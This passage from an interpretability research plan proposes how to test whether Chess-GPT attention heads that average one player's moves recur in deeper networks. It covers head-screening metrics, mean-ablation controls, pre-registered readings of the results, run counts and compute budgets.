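The hypothesis is that some heads take a nearly fixed average over one player's earlier moves, with more weight on recent ones, and write which squares that player's pieces have reached. It specifies what the heads do, but not which heads do it, how many there are or which layers they are in. Gao and Gao also decided what had to match and what could vary before they compared their three language models. They counted a result as repeated if the effect had the same sign, its confidence interval excluded zero and the random heads had no effect. They didn't require effects of the same size, and some differed by a factor of three.

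The evidence for averaging heads comes from Othello networks and from a chess network that reads one square at a time, so the hypothesis may be wrong even for Karvonen's published 8-layer Chess-GPT. Researchers would therefore test it on that network first. If the predicted averages recovered less than half of what the heads contribute, the researchers would need a better explanation before looking at the 16-layer network.

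To find candidates, they would sort pairs of positions into classes by player, distance and place within the move (since "Nf3" is three tokens). For each head they would compute how much of the variation in attention these classes explain:

Eₕ = 1 − Σ (Aₕ(i, j) − āₕ(i, j))² / Σ (Aₕ(i, j) − mₕ)²

where mₕ is the head's average weight over all pairs. A head that always takes the same average scores 1. A head that searches for a particular square scores much lower. Candidates would also have to write the right squares, as measured by probes. Once researchers had chosen cut-offs on the published network, they would apply them unchanged to every head of every other network, at all depths.

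The cut-offs must not depend on how much one head changes the output. In the Qwen3 family, Gao and Gao found that the most helpful head accounted for 22% of the score at 0.6 billion parameters but 15% at 8 billion. If the cut-off were a fixed minimum share, the same kind of head could meet it in the small model but not in the large one.

Fitting the probes, choosing the heads, estimating the averages and running the final tests would each use a separate set of 10,000 human games. Games of random legal moves would make a harder final test, because weak board tracking shows up in them first.

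### Measuring the damage

Researchers would remove the candidate heads by replacing each head's output, before the output projection, with its average for that point in the game. They would do this one head at a time, then for all the candidates together, and compare the results with those from removing other heads in the same layers.

This comparison isn't always possible in a network with eight heads per layer. If three heads in a layer are candidates, the other five give ten possible control groups of three, but if six are candidates, too few heads are left for even one group. This could easily happen, since in one Othello network every head in two of the layers attended to a single player's moves. A second control avoids the problem by using the same candidate heads but averaging over the wrong player's moves. If this works as well as averaging over the right player's moves, the explanation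 is wrong about which information the heads use.

The main measure would be how often a board probe reads the same piece on a square in the altered run as in the normal one. Only squares that have changed since the start of the game would count, because untouched squares would inflate the score. Agreement with the normal run is a better target here than agreement with the true board, because a correct explanation should also reproduce the network's mistakes. The probes would read the board at the same points as Karvonen's, which are the full stop before White's move and the space before Black's.

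The second measure is the legal-move rate, together with the total probability of legal moves, which has more room to fall. Chess-GPT writes one character at a time, so a move's probability is a product. If "N" has probability 0.4, "f" then has 0.5, "3" has 0.9 and the space that ends the move has 1, then Nf3 has probability

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18

Adding this up over all legal moves gives the total.

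An off-target check would show whether an ablation had damaged the network as a whole. Chess-GPT also has to predict where move numbers and spaces go, which requires very little information about the board, so removing heads that track pieces should hardly affect these predictions. If the log-probability of the next move number falls as much as that of legal moves, the ablation has damaged more than piece tracking.

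### Which results would mean what

Before testing any 16-layer network, researchers would write down the following interpretations of the possible results. "Recover as much" means as much as in 8-layer networks from other training runs.

| Result at 16 layers | Reading |
|---|---|
| Each head in the small network has one match, removing that match alone does similar damage, and predicted averages recover as much | Same components |
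| Removing single heads does little, removing the group does far more than removing control groups, and predicted averages for the group recover as much | Same algorithm in other components |
| Board edits and two-way swaps work, but predicted averages recover little | Same stored board, method unknown |
| Predicted averages recover little, and a rival explanation chosen beforehand recovers much more | Different method |

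The third and fourth results are easy to confuse because, when an explanation fails in a larger network, the network might use another method or the same method in a form that the screen didn't detect. Only a rival explanation that succeeds is good evidence of another method. One candidate is that an attention head finds the latest move to a given square and copies the piece letter. Another is that the network combines moves in pairs.

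Mixed results are quite likely. A 16-layer network could rely on averages for occupancy but not for piece type, or could rely on them only in the opening. Researchers should therefore report R separately for occupancy and piece type, and for early and late moves.

Testing the link between heads and neurons could strengthen the second reading. Gao and Gao removed one signal only from the input of the heads thought to read it. In chess, researchers could likewise remove the candidates' output only from the input of the MLP neurons thought to use it. If the board record survives, the neurons must get their information elsewhere.

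Writing predictions down early matters because some will fail. Gao and Gao predicted that the combined effect of the heads that suppress the correct label would grow with every increase in model size. The effect grew up to 4 billion parameters, then fell slightly at 8 billion. Without the written prediction, it would have been easy to describe the whole pattern as growth.

### How many networks to train

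Because training runs can differ by chance, the test needs several networks of each size. Suppose that researchers train five of each and that depth makes no difference to R. The chance that the four lowest scores all belong to 16-layer networks is

(5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ≈ 2.4%

If at least four of the five deeper networks score below every shallow one, depth is a better explanation than luck. With three networks of each size, even the clearest possible result, in which all three deeper networks score below every shallow one, would happen by chance 5% of the time.

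Each training run needs its own starting weights and order of games. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3 models with the same number of layers had many of their strongest heads in the same places, but couldn't tell whether this came from the starting weights, the order of the data or the task. If two chess networks started from the same random seed, matching heads could have the same number just because of the seed.

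Width and training also need runs of their own. The number of weights in these networks is roughly 12 × layers × width², so an 8-layer network with a width of 720 has about

12 × 8 × 720² ≈ 50 million

weights, the same as the 16-layer version. Keeping eight heads per layer makes each head wider but leaves their number unchanged. For longer training, researchers would have to start again instead of continuing a finished run, because the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end.

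The training games matter too. In an early round of Karvonen's experiments, probe accuracy was 98.0% for an 8-layer network and 98.6% for a 16-layer one, both trained on human games. A 16-layer network trained on games by the Stockfish engine reached 99.2%, a gain as large as the one seen with doubled depth. Training data can also determine whether a mechanism forms. Gao and Gao trained small networks from scratch and looked for a signal that switches on label lookup only when some label has appeared twice. The signal was absent in all six runs on two kinds of data. On a third kind, where lookup was useless unless a label repeated, it appeared in all four of the runs that learned the task. All the chess runs should therefore use the same 16 million human games.

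Karvonen reports that the 8-layer network took 72 hours to train on one RTX 3090 graphics card and the 16-layer one took 38 hours on four, or 152 card-hours. The amounts of computing time in the last two rows are estimates based on those figures.

| Networks | Layers | Width | Training steps | Runs | Card-hours per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 512 | 600,000 | 5 | 72 | 360 |
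| Deeper | 16 | 512 | 600,000 | 5 | 152 | 760 |
| Wider | 8 | 720 | 600,000 | 5 | 152 | 760 |
| Longer training | 8 | 512 | 1,200,000 | 5 | 144 | 720 |

The 20 runs would take 2,600 card-hours, or about two weeks on eight cards. Comparing depth alone would take ten runs and 1,120 card-hours, or less than six days on the same cards. Single-head ablations would add little time. Huang's main experiment on GPT-2 small, a network more than twice the size of the larger Chess-GPT, ran in 199 seconds on an ordinary processor. The group controls would take longer because the test games must be run again for each random group.
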